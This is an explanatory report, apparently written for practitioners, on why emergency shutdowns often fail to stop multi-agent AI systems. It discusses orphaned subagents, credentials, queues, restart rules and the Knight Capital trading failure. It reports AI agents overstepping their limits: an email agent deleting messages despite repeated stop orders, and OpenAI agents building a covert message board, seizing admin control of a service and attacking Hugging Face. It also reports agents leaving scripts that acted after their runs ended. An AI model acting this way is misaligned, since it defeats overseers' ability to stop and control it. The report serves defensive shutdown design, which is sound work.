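# Whether an emergency shutdown reliably stops a complex AI system

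## What does it mean to shut down an AI system that has many parts?

An emergency shutdown of an AI system is a stop that people order because they think it is dangerous to let the system keep running, and it should take effect immediately. Unlike an escalator, which has one stop button, many AI systems can't be stopped from a single point, because they consist of a top-level agent that directs other agents, ordinary programs, queues of pending work and services belonging to other companies. Halting the top-level agent may therefore cause only a partial shutdown, in which some parts stop while others keep acting. Whether a shutdown is complete depends on where in the system the order takes effect and on what counts as having stopped.

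### The parts of an agent system

The central part of the system is a large language model, which only takes in text and produces text. When asked to send an email, the model produces only a request, as the legal scholar Perez points out in *The Law of Stop* (2026). Another program with access to the mail account must carry out that request to send the email.

The harness is the software around a model that runs it in a loop and turns its outputs into actions. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, the harness acts through the available tools, and the outcome returns to the model as new input. The harness also keeps track of the task between calls to the model, a function that *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) includes in its definition. Because the harness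 holds the record of the task, shutting off the model does not erase that record, and the harness can resume where it left off if it regains access to the model.

An agent consists of a model and a harness. An orchestrator is the top-level agent that divides a task and hands the pieces to other agents or programs. A subagent is an agent that another agent has started to do part of its task. The engineering paper *RocketSmith* (2026) describes a subagent as having its own instructions, selection of tools and context window (the text a model can draw on at one time). When the subagent finishes, the agent that started it receives a summary of its final response. The orchestrator may therefore have no record of a program that a subagent launched.

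Such a program needs no model and can run by itself once started. A queue holds work to be run later at a fixed pace, and a schedule starts work at a set time. Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let a part use an account or a service. Shared memory carries information between agents and can remain after all of them have stopped. It may be as simple as a folder that several agents read and write. Other companies control the outside services and run them on their own machines.

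### A purchasing system as an example

A hypothetical firm has handed its purchasing to a system of AI agents. An orchestrator reads the stock figures and divides the buying among four subagents. Three run on the firm's servers, and the fourth runs on a supplier's machines and uses the supplier's account with a model provider. One of the firm's subagents has started a price-checking program. Approved orders go into a queue on the firm's servers, which sends them to suppliers at two a minute. The parts that deal with suppliers use firm-issued credentials that stay valid for 60 minutes. A scheduled job starts the whole system at 02:00 each night.

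At 14:00 one day, a manager finds that the orchestrator is buying far too much and switches it off. The other parts receive no command to stop. The queue still holds 60 orders and keeps sending them to suppliers until 14:30. New credentials issued just before the shutdown work until 15:00, and at 02:00 the nightly job starts a new orchestrator.

The example is somewhat more advanced than common practice. Reid and colleagues, who consulted a selection of firms up to mid-2026, found that few organisations deliberately connect their agents to one another, although commercial coding tools already start worker agents in parallel. Purchasing agents are also in use. Pactum runs agents that negotiate with suppliers for Walmart within set limits, though people still negotiate on the suppliers' side.

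### The levels at which a stop can act

The mildest way to stop an AI system is to instruct the model to stop working. This works only if the model produces the output that ends the loop, and Perez regards even a firmly worded instruction as only one more consideration for the model to weigh. Agents can also obey too readily. Perez cites a case in which an agent shut itself down and deleted its files because a stranger it mistook for its owner told it to. Instructions also don't reach parts of the system that don't read them, such as a queue.

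Ending the agent's process (the running copy of its harness) doesn't require the model's cooperation, but it stops only that process. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) lists what may survive: work the agent has delegated, actions it has scheduled, programs it has launched and instructions it has saved. Subagents that keep running after the agent that started them has stopped are called orphaned subagents, and Reid and colleagues treat them as a governance failure in their own right.

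An operator can instead leave the processes running but take away their credentials, which is called revocation. The parts then lose the accounts through which they act. Okta, a company that manages digital identities, offers a manual kill switch that lets an administrator disable an agent's record, the linked application and the server that authorises it. The agent can then obtain no new tokens, the temporary passes that open a service, but tokens it already holds remain valid until they expire unless the administrator revokes them too. In the purchasing system, failing to revoke them would leave up to an hour of access, twice as long as the queue needs to empty. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells a switch that blocks credentials for a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, as Axios reports in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

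A network block keeps the system's parts from reaching anything outside the boundary it sets. Lu counts it among the controls that work without understanding what the agent is planning, which is an advantage against a capable agent. But it does not prevent damage inside the boundary. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* warns that a correctly isolated process can still carry out an unauthorised and destructive operation in its own workspace. The block also has no effect on an agent running on somebody else's network.

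The next level down is the service that runs the model. If the provider stops answering requests, the agents cannot plan further steps, but tool calls they have already issued still go ahead, and programs that do not use a model keep running. It can also be hard to limit the shutdown to particular users. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez recounts that the company could not sort its users by nationality and withdrew both models from everyone.

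The common picture of a shutdown is least accurate for the power supply, which most people see as the last resort. The Indian Express (2026) notes that the infrastructure behind AI systems spans many data centres, with backup systems that preserve workloads through an outage. Cutting the power in one place stops only the machines there. It may also destroy logs that investigators need, and according to Perez's analysis, it does not recall messages already sent or reverse payments already made.

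The table applies each of these stops to the purchasing system at 14:00.

| Stop at 14:00 | What it leaves |
|---|---|
| Instruction to the orchestrator | All other parts, and the orchestrator too if the model does not comply |
| End of the orchestrator's process | Four subagents, the price checker, the queue until 14:30, credentials until 15:00, the 02:00 job |
| Revocation of the firm's credentials | All processes; the unsent orders; the fourth subagent until the supplier's platform registers the revocation; the 02:00 job |
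| Block on the firm's network | Processes on the firm's servers; orders that can go out once the block ends; the fourth subagent |
| End of model service to the firm's account | The price checker, the queue, the credentials, the fourth subagent, the 02:00 job |
| Power cut at the firm | The fourth subagent; orders saved on disk; the 02:00 job, if power is back by then |

Combining levels closes many of these gaps, but one party can seldom do this alone. Perez divides the levels slightly differently and counts the processors as a separate one. In this scheme, the model provider controls the model, the deploying firm controls access to tools, and a data centre or utility controls the electricity. Perez also concedes that the list could be extended. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation during a test set up a message board, and about 700 of them then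 attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. That channel between agents was another place to intervene, and none of the forty laws, standards and company policies that Perez surveyed addresses it.

### Four conditions of a complete shutdown

A shutdown is complete when every part has stopped acting, nothing will start the work again, the surroundings are in a safe state, and someone can confirm all this. These conditions follow from the procedure Lu proposes for tests of AI systems, in which a controller cancels running and pending tasks, disables schedules and saved instructions, and revokes access. An independent verifier then checks the result. A firm that buys through other companies' platforms will find these conditions harder to meet because it does not control the whole environment, as a tester usually does.

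"Stopped acting" applies to the whole system, including the queue and the subagent on the supplier's platform. It is a weaker requirement than "stopped running", because a price checker that keeps running without network access or credentials can't place orders. But the checker may become active again when the network returns, so a separate condition must rule out restarts. A restart path is anything left in place that can restart stopped work. The 02:00 job is the clearest example, since it could bring the system back overnight even if the firm had stopped every part by 14:01.

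A safe state is one in which people can leave a system without harm following, and the system does not have to be switched off. If the firm's production line depends on that afternoon's deliveries, stopping every order would prevent the overbuying but also idle the line. Where a service has to continue, Lu would have a trusted replacement take over before the agent stops. Lu also concedes that a shutdown may not undo what has already happened outside the system. Orders that suppliers accepted before 14:00 therefore stand until a person cancels them. The EU's AI Act requires certain systems to be able to halt "in a safe state", but Perez found no definition of the term in the Act.

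Confirmation can fail even when every other step succeeds. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Until then, Hugging Face could see that the activity on its own systems had stopped, but it could not tell whether the source had. The purchasing firm would have a similar problem with its fourth subagent, because it can inspect its own servers but has to rely on the supplier for information about the supplier's platform. Lu points out that even a proper check confirms only what it covers. In an emergency, the check should come after the stop so that it doesn't delay the shutdown.

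These conditions can also conflict. Cutting power stops the firm's servers quickly, but it may erase the evidence that would confirm the stop.

### What the stop categories for machines mean for software

Makers of industrial machinery met the conflict between a fast stop and a safe one long ago. The international standard IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop:

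- **Category 0** is the immediate removal of power from the actuators, the components that move the machine. Schneider Electric, an equipment manufacturer, describes it as an uncontrolled stop.
- **Category 1** is a controlled stop. The actuators keep their power while they bring the machine to a halt, and lose it once the machine is still.
- **Category 2** is a controlled stop after which the power stays on. In Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, a page from a manual for robot arms, the arm keeps to its trajectory while it stops, and its drives remain powered afterwards.

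According to *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the manufacturer wenglor, stop categories 0 and 1 may be used in case of danger. Category 2 may not, and is used instead to change the operating mode.

The categories concern power to the actuators. In an agent system, the nearest counterpart to that power is the credentials and connections that turn a model's output into an action. A category 0 stop then resembles what TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* calls a hard stop, which immediately breaks network connections, ends the running software, and revokes access and keys. In the purchasing system, it would interrupt the queue partway through its work, so an order might reach a supplier without being recorded in the firm's own books.

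A category 1 stop would close the queue to new orders, let the order in transmission finish, record which orders had gone out, and only then revoke the credentials and end the processes. At two orders a minute, this might take half a minute. The main drawbacks are that the system can still act during that time and that an orderly finish relies on parts the operator may have just stopped trusting.

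The software version of a category 2 stop is a pause. TechTarget describes a session quarantine, which suspends a troublesome thread or queue of transactions without crashing the agent. The 60 orders stay where they are and the processes wait, so staff can examine both. A pause is the easiest stop to reverse, which also makes it a poor way to end an emergency shutdown, because the system keeps its means to act and lifting the pause is enough to restart it. It could still serve as the first step of a category 1 stop.

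Cutting power immediately, known as a category 0 stop, is not always the cautious choice. A fixed robot arm comes to rest when it loses power, but a walking robot falls over, possibly onto someone. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a walking robot that Siemens engineers designed to respond to an emergency stop by standing still and keeping its balance with the power on. They tentatively likened this to category 1, in which power is cut only after the machine has stopped. They did not claim that the complete chain was certifiable, because the safe state depended on the robot's own balancing software, which ran on hardware without a safety rating. Abruptly stopping an agent system that runs a necessary service can likewise cause harm, and a safer stop may depend on the system's own software.

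After any stop, the robot stays where it is until an operator has cleared the cause and acknowledged it by hand. Machinery standards require that a machine not restart automatically after an emergency stop. The purchasing system violates this requirement by restarting automatically at 02:00 every night.

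## Why do subordinate parts keep running when the top-level controller is cut off?

Most subordinate parts need the top-level controller to start their work but not to continue it. Once the controller has started a subagent, launched a program or put an order in a queue, other systems keep that work going. The operating system gives the program processor time, separate software processes the queue, outside services accept credentials that have not expired, and another company's machines may run part of the system. Stopping the controller prevents new instructions but does not cancel earlier ones.

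Subordinate parts can keep running even when no model resists shutdown. Most of the causes are ordinary engineering, and engineers often want this behavior because it lets a service survive a crash of the software that manages it.

### Asking an agent to stop and ending its process

The simplest case is one agent on one computer. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw, an open-source harness, to sort her email. Willison (2026) reproduced her account on his weblog and described a screenshot of the exchange. She had told the agent to check an inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and do nothing until she said so, but it started deleting anyway. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing, and at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop. The agent kept issuing deletion commands. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the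 Mac mini that hosted it.

The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes the executive telling the agent afterwards that she couldn't get it to stop until she "killed all the processes on the host". Her earlier messages could stop the agent only if the model complied, whereas the operating system ends a process regardless of what the model outputs.

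Yue attributes the failure to compaction, in which a harness condenses the earlier part of a long conversation to make room for more. Her workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which removed her instruction to wait for approval. This does not obviously explain why three new messages had no effect, and her post gives no reason for that. The model may have received them and carried on, or the harness may have delivered them too late. A user watching from a phone would have trouble telling which had happened.

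The accounts also differ on details. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director* counts two orders to stop, but the screenshot shows three. Reid and colleagues mention the case in passing and say the agent deleted all of Yue's emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them. According to the agent's reply to Yue, it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails. An agent's report of its own actions is weak evidence, but this figure fits the bulk deletion commands in the screenshot.

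The agent added that it had saved a rule in its memory to show the plan and get explicit approval before acting. Like the instruction that failed, the rule is text that works only if it is in the context window and the model follows it.

Killing the processes stopped the deletions because the processes all ran on one machine and the agent was issuing the deletions itself, a batch at a time. If the agent had set up a rule at the mail provider to delete everything older than a certain date, the deletions could have continued after Yue killed the processes. Systems with many parts routinely hand off work in this way, so it can keep running without the part that started it.

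### Programs that outlive the program that started them

On Linux, the operating system of most servers, a running program is called a process. A process (the parent) can start other processes (its children), which do not automatically end when the parent ends.

When a process's parent ends, Linux assigns the orphaned process a new parent, according to the Linux manual page *PR_SET_CHILD_SUBREAPER(2const)*. The new parent is the nearest living ancestor that has registered for this role or, if there is none, init, the first process to start on the machine. Any later request for the number of the orphan's parent returns the new parent's number. Much cloud software runs in containers, which are closed-off environments with their own process numbering. There, an orphan normally passes to the first process inside the container, as Kerrisk documents in *pid_namespaces.7*.

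The new parent clears the orphan's entry from the system's records once the orphan ends, but it does not supervise the orphan's work. An orphaned price checker can go on checking prices for as long as it is programmed to.

The change of parent also makes orphans harder to trace. Suppose an operator of the purchasing system kills the subagent that started the price checker, then uses the subagent's process number to search for the programs it launched. The price checker won't appear, because Linux now lists it under another parent. To find it, the operator needs a separate record of which agent started what. Lu proposes that the surrounding environment keep such records where the agents cannot alter them.

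### Orphaned subagents

An orphaned subagent can do more than an orphaned price checker because it still has its own harness and access to a model. It can plan, call tools and change its approach when something fails, and it may need nothing from the orchestrator between receiving its task and reporting back.

In an August 2026 report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues describe subagents that "continue running invisibly and ungoverned" after someone terminates the supervisor agent that launched them. They limit the problem to deployments in which agents can start other agents. They attribute it to gaps in identity management, which tracks which agents exist and what authority each has, and in lifecycle management, which covers an agent from start to end. The report lists the problem under unauthorised instances, although the subagents may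 have had every permission they needed when they started.

Reid and colleagues base this account on analysis and do not report a case in which a system failed this way. They warn that real-world data on agent failures is scarce, because public databases record only harms that have become public and companies have reputations to protect. The lack of a documented case is therefore weak evidence that the failure is rare.

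There is better evidence that subagents can outlive their orchestrator than there is about how often they do. A subagent's harness is an ordinary process, or a group of them, so the Linux manual's rule on orphaned processes applies to it. How often subagents are orphaned depends on how developers build the harness. Subagents that run inside the orchestrator's process end when it does, while those that run separately survive unless the harness includes a step to stop them.

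### Remote jobs and queued commands

When a person or an agent starts a job on a distant machine, the connection delivers the request and the distant machine runs the job. Breaking the connection afterwards often has no effect on the job. For example, Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across a group of machines, runs programs in units called pods. Its documentation explains that a user whose debugging session loses its connection can attach to it again, and it includes repeated reminders to delete the debugging pod when finished. In one example, the user starts a pod whose only task is to wait for a day. Closing the window in which the user typed the command would not stop the pod early, so someone has to delete it with a second command.

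If an operator shuts down an agent before it has sent the commands to delete its remote jobs, those jobs can keep running. The notes on where to find them may have been in the agent's context.

Queues separate an order from its sender even further. The orchestrator writes an order into the queue, and a different program, usually called a worker, retrieves it and carries it out. Unless a designer has added a check, the worker does this even if the sender no longer exists. A queue may also have several workers. *Static stability using Availability Zones*, an Amazon Builders' Library article on how Amazon builds its cloud services, describes a fleet of machines that is spread over several sites and processes messages from one queue. When one site fails, its machines stop and the others take over their share without anyone intervening. Switching off a few workers would therefore not stop that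 queue from being processed.

Once a command leaves the firm, other companies' software carries it out. An opinion piece in Gulf News notes that a business that stops an agent after it has sent a payment instruction still has to find out whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop. The piece also warns that a quiet dashboard can suggest the problem is over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions. It reports that August guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said emergency controls may need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and their models, because ending the agents' own processes may not be enough.

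### Credentials and agents of other organisations

A service that receives a request checks whether the credential is genuine and still valid, but usually not whether the agent that first obtained it is still running. Any subagent or program with a valid credential can therefore keep using it after the orchestrator's process ends.

A part's remaining access depends on when it last renewed its credential. In the purchasing system, a part that renewed its 60-minute credential just before the shutdown has the full hour left, and one that renewed at 13:05 has five minutes. If the parts renew at random times, each has 30 minutes left on average, but the system keeps some access until the last credential expires. With *n* parts renewing independently, that takes 60 × *n*/(*n* + 1) minutes on average, which is 48 minutes for four parts and gets closer to the full hour as the number of parts grows.

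This calculation assumes that the parts cannot renew their credentials without the orchestrator. If a surviving subagent can request a new credential from the issuing service, and that service is not configured to refuse, the subagent's access has no fixed end.

Parts that belong to another organisation raise a different problem, because that organisation's administrators control them. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how far one organisation's control extends. Under what they call singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can act on all of them directly. Under federated governance, several organisations run agents in a shared environment under agreed rules, and no single organisation can control the whole. Open environments, such as the public internet, have no central authority.

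The purchasing system combines singular and federated governance. The firm can end the three subagents on its own servers at any time, but it can only ask the supplier to end the fourth, which runs on the supplier's machines. The supplier's response depends on their agreement and on who is at work at the time. Reid and colleagues point out that the interests of participating organisations may diverge. A supplier earns money from excess orders, so it has less reason than the firm to hurry. The same difficulty can arise within one company, where Reid and colleagues count any unit with its own authority, even a single team, as an organisation.

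### Why engineers design systems to survive the loss of control

Cloud companies build systems to keep working without their controller. The Amazon article divides a system into two planes. The control plane makes changes, such as adding, deleting or modifying resources, and delivers those changes to wherever they must take effect. The data plane does the daily work of existing resources.

Amazon's EC2 service, which rents out virtual computers, has a control plane and a data plane. To launch a new computer, the control plane finds a physical server, allocates a network connection, prepares storage, generates credentials and installs the rules for which traffic may pass. After that, the data plane carries the computer's traffic and reads and writes its stored data. Amazon gives each physical server a local copy of the information it needs to route traffic, so the server can do this without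 consulting the control plane.

Amazon calls the resulting property static stability, meaning that the overall system keeps working when something it depends on becomes impaired. It may miss updates, but whatever worked before the failure continues to work. Amazon gives several reasons for wanting this. Most customers care more about the computers they already have running than about being able to launch new ones. The data plane also handles far more activity than the control plane, often by orders of magnitude, and the control plane has more moving parts, which makes it more likely to fail.

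Static stability can interfere with an emergency shutdown because the updates that fail to arrive can include the order to stop. Amazon lists deleted resources and new traffic rules among the changes that a system may not receive while the control plane is impaired. An operator might use such a rule to cut an agent off from the network. If the control plane is impaired at that moment, the rule may not reach the server, leaving the agent's existing connections open.

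Kubernetes has a similar division. Operators start, change and stop pods through the API server, and a program on each machine, the kubelet, runs the pods there. According to the documentation, if the API server crashes or its machine shuts down, operators are "unable to stop, update, or start" pods, but existing pods should continue to work normally unless they depend on the Kubernetes API. If the API server loses its stored data, the kubelets cannot reach it but keep running the same pods, and someone has to restore or recreate the data by hand.

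A broken network connection is harder to interpret because the two halves of the system can't communicate, and each treats the other as down. The control plane lists a machine it can't reach as not ready, marks its condition as unknown, and evicts its pods after five minutes. If the machine has failed, the pods are no longer running, as the documentation says of evicted pods. If only the connection has failed, the machine can't receive the eviction order and its kubelet may still be running the pods, so an eviction record doesn't prove that the work has stopped. Switching off the machine stops its pods, although Kubernetes may start replacements elsewhere.

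In the purchasing system, the orchestrator acts as the control plane, and the queue and its connections to suppliers act as the data plane. Switching off only the orchestrator is therefore a poor choice. The shutdown at 14:00 left the waiting orders in place and removed the one component that had an overview of them. Before then, the orchestrator could have withdrawn those orders and told its subagents to finish. Shutting down a Kubernetes API server to halt a runaway program would be a similar mistake, because the program would keep running without the usual way of stopping it.

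The means of cancelling work should be outside the orchestrator. Leaving the orchestrator on long enough to clean up would mean relying on a system the manager has just stopped trusting.

Persistence is useful when the orchestrator crashes, because a firm would not want its deliveries to stop every time that happened. But in both a crash and an emergency shutdown, subordinate parts stop receiving instructions. A queue that continues after a crash will therefore also continue after a shutdown, unless it receives a signal that distinguishes the two. Designers can use leases, so that a part stops when nobody renews its permission to run, but then an accidental crash stops the work too.

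### The purchasing system after 14:00

When the manager kills only the orchestrator at 14:00, the three subagents on the firm's servers become orphans. They run as separate processes, so they carry on with their tasks through the firm's account with the model provider. The price checker still has its parent, the subagent that started it, and continues as before.

At 14:00 the queue holds 60 orders, and it sends two a minute. The example assumes that only the orchestrator could approve orders, so no new ones join. If the manager thinks to pause the queue at 14:10, the firm can hold back 40 orders. At 14:20 it can hold back 20. By 14:30 the queue is empty, and the firm's order screen shows no further activity.

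The subagents can still act at that point because credentials issued just before 14:00 work until 15:00. A subagent could use them to accept a price or change the quantity on an existing order without going through the queue. A manager who judged the shutdown by the queue alone would declare it finished up to half an hour too early. From 15:00 onwards, suppliers reject requests from the three subagents. The subagents' processes may keep running, and each failed attempt may lead to another call to the model, which the firm pays for.

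The fourth subagent depends on nothing that the firm runs, so it continues until its own task ends. The expiry at 15:00 should stop it from acting in the firm's name, provided that the supplier's platform checks it. The subagent can still do anything that the supplier's permissions allow, such as preparing further offers. When it finishes, it will try to send a summary to the orchestrator, which no longer exists.

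The half hour and the hour follow from the rates chosen for the example, and a longer queue or longer-lasting credentials would extend them.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The most expensive documented case of this kind involved an automated trading system at Knight Capital, years before AI agents came into use. Knight was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in American listed shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, described what went wrong in an order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

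Knight's order router, SMARS, was structured much like an orchestrator with subagents. It received "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's trading platform and split them into "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges and other trading venues. An old function in the router, Power Peg, used to count the shares bought or sold for each parent order and stop sending child orders when the parent order was complete.

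Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting function to an earlier point in the router's code and did not test Power Peg again. From then on, Power Peg could still send child orders, but it no longer had the count that triggered it to stop.

In July 2012 Knight prepared its router for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had activated that function. Technicians installed the new code in stages, starting on 27 July, but one technician did not copy it to the last of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

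On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which sent child orders in rapid succession. It kept sending them after the parent orders were complete because the part of Knight's system that had recorded their completion did not pass that information to the router.

Knight's staff then made the problem worse. They searched for the cause while the system remained connected to the market, and in one attempted fix they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Undoing the latest change is often a sensible first step when software fails, but these servers still contained the old code, and without the new code the flag activated Power Peg on them too. More of the incoming parent orders then produced endless child orders.

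In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 parent orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion it had not meant to sell. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, roughly $10 million for each minute the router ran. Other investors were also affected, as the prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight's trades made up over half the volume.

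An internal system began emailing a group of Knight staff at about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30. It sent 97 emails, which named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. After the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to any control that would block further orders. The monitoring tool relied on people to watch it, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

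The SEC criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally. It also found that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Disconnecting the router would have worked even if nobody understood Power Peg, whereas the repair required a diagnosis that staff did not yet have. One of Knight's trading groups already had some strategies that automatically stopped trading when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, which the SEC (2013) announced as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

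## What can start a stopped system again?

Stopping a program ends the running copy but leaves in place whatever started it. Software can then launch a new copy because a rule requires it, a scheduled time arrives or a message has gone unanswered. Other agents may resume the work from information the stopped copy saved. People can also restart a system, as OpenAI did in July 2026, two days after taking a compromised service offline. Orphaned subagents and other processes that never stopped are a separate problem.

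### Restart rules

On most Linux servers, a program called systemd starts long-running programs, called services, and can restart them when they fail. Automatic restart is off by default, but the manual page *systemd.service(5)* recommends it for long-running services. By default, systemd waits 100 milliseconds before restarting a service.

Whether a service restarts depends on how the operator stops it. If the operator stops it through systemd, it stays down. If the operator ends the process directly, whether systemd restarts it depends on its restart rule and how the process ended. Under the recommended setting, systemd treats an ordinary termination signal as a clean exit and leaves the service off. It treats a forced kill, which an operator might use in an emergency, as a failure, and can start a new copy a tenth of a second later.

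A schedule, such as the purchasing system's 02:00 job, starts work whether the last run finished, crashed or stopped on a manager's order.

Message queues restart work one item at a time. The broker, the software that runs a queue, holds each message until a worker acknowledges it. If the worker disconnects first, the broker delivers the message again, as LavinMQ's *AMQP 0-9-1 Overview* and RabbitMQ's *Consumer Acknowledgements and Publisher Confirms* explain. Killing a worker that is handling an order breaks its connection, so the order goes to the next worker. If the first worker had already sent the order to the supplier but had not yet acknowledged it, the supplier receives it twice.

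Workers can also keep trying to reconnect to the broker. Spring's *Resilience*, part of the documentation for a widely used Java toolkit, describes a component that endlessly tries to restart the program that receives messages after a connection drops. If the purchasing firm blocked its network for an hour, workers built this way would resume soon after the block ended, without anyone starting them.

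A standby copy is a second instance that takes over when the main one fails. It usually does so when signals from the main copy stop, whatever the cause. If the firm kept a standby orchestrator on another server, switching off the main one at 14:00 could put the standby in charge.

### One replacement cycle

In Kubernetes, an operator declares how many pods, or running copies of a program, should exist, and a component called a ReplicaSet creates or deletes pods to match that number. According to the Kubernetes documentation page *ReplicaSet*, the component replaces a pod that ends for any reason, including deletion by a person.

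Suppose the purchasing firm runs its order-sending worker this way, with the desired number of pods set to one. At 14:05 an operator deletes the worker's pod but leaves that number unchanged.

1. The worker shuts down, and its connection to the queue closes.
2. The broker returns any order that the worker had not acknowledged to the queue.
3. The ReplicaSet counts the pods that carry the worker's label and finds none, although the desired number is one.
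4. It creates a pod from a stored template, which specifies the software to run. The new pod has a new name.
5. The new worker connects to the queue and takes the next order.

In a training exercise from iximiuz Labs' *The reconcile loop*, the replacement pod appears within a second. The firm's queue sends one order every 30 seconds, so an interruption this short might not delay any orders. An operator who looks for the old pod by name won't find it and may conclude that the stop worked.

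Deleting the new pod repeats the cycle. Killing the process inside the pod doesn't help either, because the kubelet on that machine restarts it there. The operator has to set the desired number of copies to zero. In the arrangement that Kubernetes recommends, a higher-level object called a Deployment manages the ReplicaSet, so the operator has to change the number in the Deployment. An autoscaler, which adjusts the number to match demand, may also interfere. In the documentation's example, the minimum is three copies, so if an operator cut the program to one, the autoscaler would raise it to three again.

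Quarantining a pod, like deleting it, can cause Kubernetes to start a replacement. Investigators who want to examine a suspect pod can remove it from the set by changing its label, but the pod keeps running. The firm would then have two workers, and the suspect pod could go on sending orders until someone cut it off from the queue.

Kubernetes is working correctly in all of these cases. The desired number of pods is a standing instruction to keep the program running, and deleting a pod does not change that number.

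### Triggers that act on silence

Some programs start work because another program has stopped. Lu gives the example of a program that begins a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from an agent. Stopping the agent ends the signal, which starts the task. Lu proposes that the shutdown controller disable the waiting task before it stops the agent.

Someone may have installed such a trigger for a good reason. Suppose the purchasing firm once missed a day of deliveries because its orchestrator crashed, and then installed a backup program. The orchestrator sends the backup a signal every minute, and the backup places a standard set of orders after three missed signals. When the manager switches off the orchestrator at 14:00 because it is buying too much, the backup starts buying at about 14:03, so a check at 14:01 would find nothing wrong.

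A lease stops a part when an expected signal doesn't arrive. In other common designs, a missing signal starts something instead, which can restart a stopped system. For example, systemd can require a service to send a regular keep-alive signal. If the signal stops, systemd ends the service and, under the recommended restart setting, launches it again. Systemd can also run a list of commands after a service stops, even if the operator used systemd to stop it. These commands are meant for cleanup, but they aren't limited to it.

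Groups of AI agents can develop similar rules without a programmer writing them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), produced by METR, which evaluates AI models, with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines the July attack on Hugging Face. It describes a team of agents in which one was responsible for a shared file. When the file disappeared and that agent didn't respond, another announced a countdown, received no objection and replaced the file. In another exchange, an agent announced a plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none came. If operators stop only some members of such a group, the others may take over their duties, and the stopped agents can no longer object to anyone's plan.

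Some of these agents also left scripts that would send a message to a shared board after the agents' own runs had ended, while automated software was scoring their work. METR counted 351 messages connected with such scripts, and some of the early ones were false alarms that the agents had set off by accident.

### What survives in memory and training

Stored information can restart work only if an agent reads it and takes up the work. Besides saved instructions, Lu names shared memory and modified configurations as things that may affect other agents after a run ends. If another agent has already acted on the saved instructions, deleting them is not enough, and operators may have to stop that agent's work too.

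In a handover documented by METR, an agent compressed its notes on 9 July and posted them to a shared board for a new agent that had the same task and far more computing budget left. The new agent went on to direct hundreds of others, so stopping the agent that wrote the notes would no longer have ended its project. Resetting an agent's working environment also returned its memory to an earlier state, but left the messages it had posted on the board.

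A changed configuration is harder to notice because it can take effect without any agent reading it. Suppose the old purchasing orchestrator had raised the stock level that triggers a reorder. The new one would overbuy from 02:00 onwards, even if the firm had deleted every old agent and all their notes.

A model's habits from training stay in its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Deleting every running copy removes those copies' conversations, but anyone who later starts a new copy from the same weights gets the same habits. These can include unintended shortcuts, because training strengthens behaviour that earns reward. Getting rid of such a habit takes further training or a different model.

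In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI describes such a habit in the model that drove the attack. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents collaborated through improvised channels when the tool was off, and the training reinforced this. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

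### The OpenAI agents, May to July 2026

The events began on 12 May, when an agent in a training run could not complete its task because it had no access to a file it needed. It left a note asking for the file. The note was in an internal service that supplied software packages to many agents. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. OpenAI had given the agents credentials for the service, so they didn't need a security flaw to do this. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and saw instances of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.

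On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws, gained administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to the test and to the improvised message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. The agents' own heavy use made the service unavailable late on 4 July.

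On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken over the service. OpenAI took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. OpenAI had blocked known weaknesses, restricted the requests agents could make and stopped giving new workloads the shared credential. The rebuild also cleared the message board. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the new version failed.

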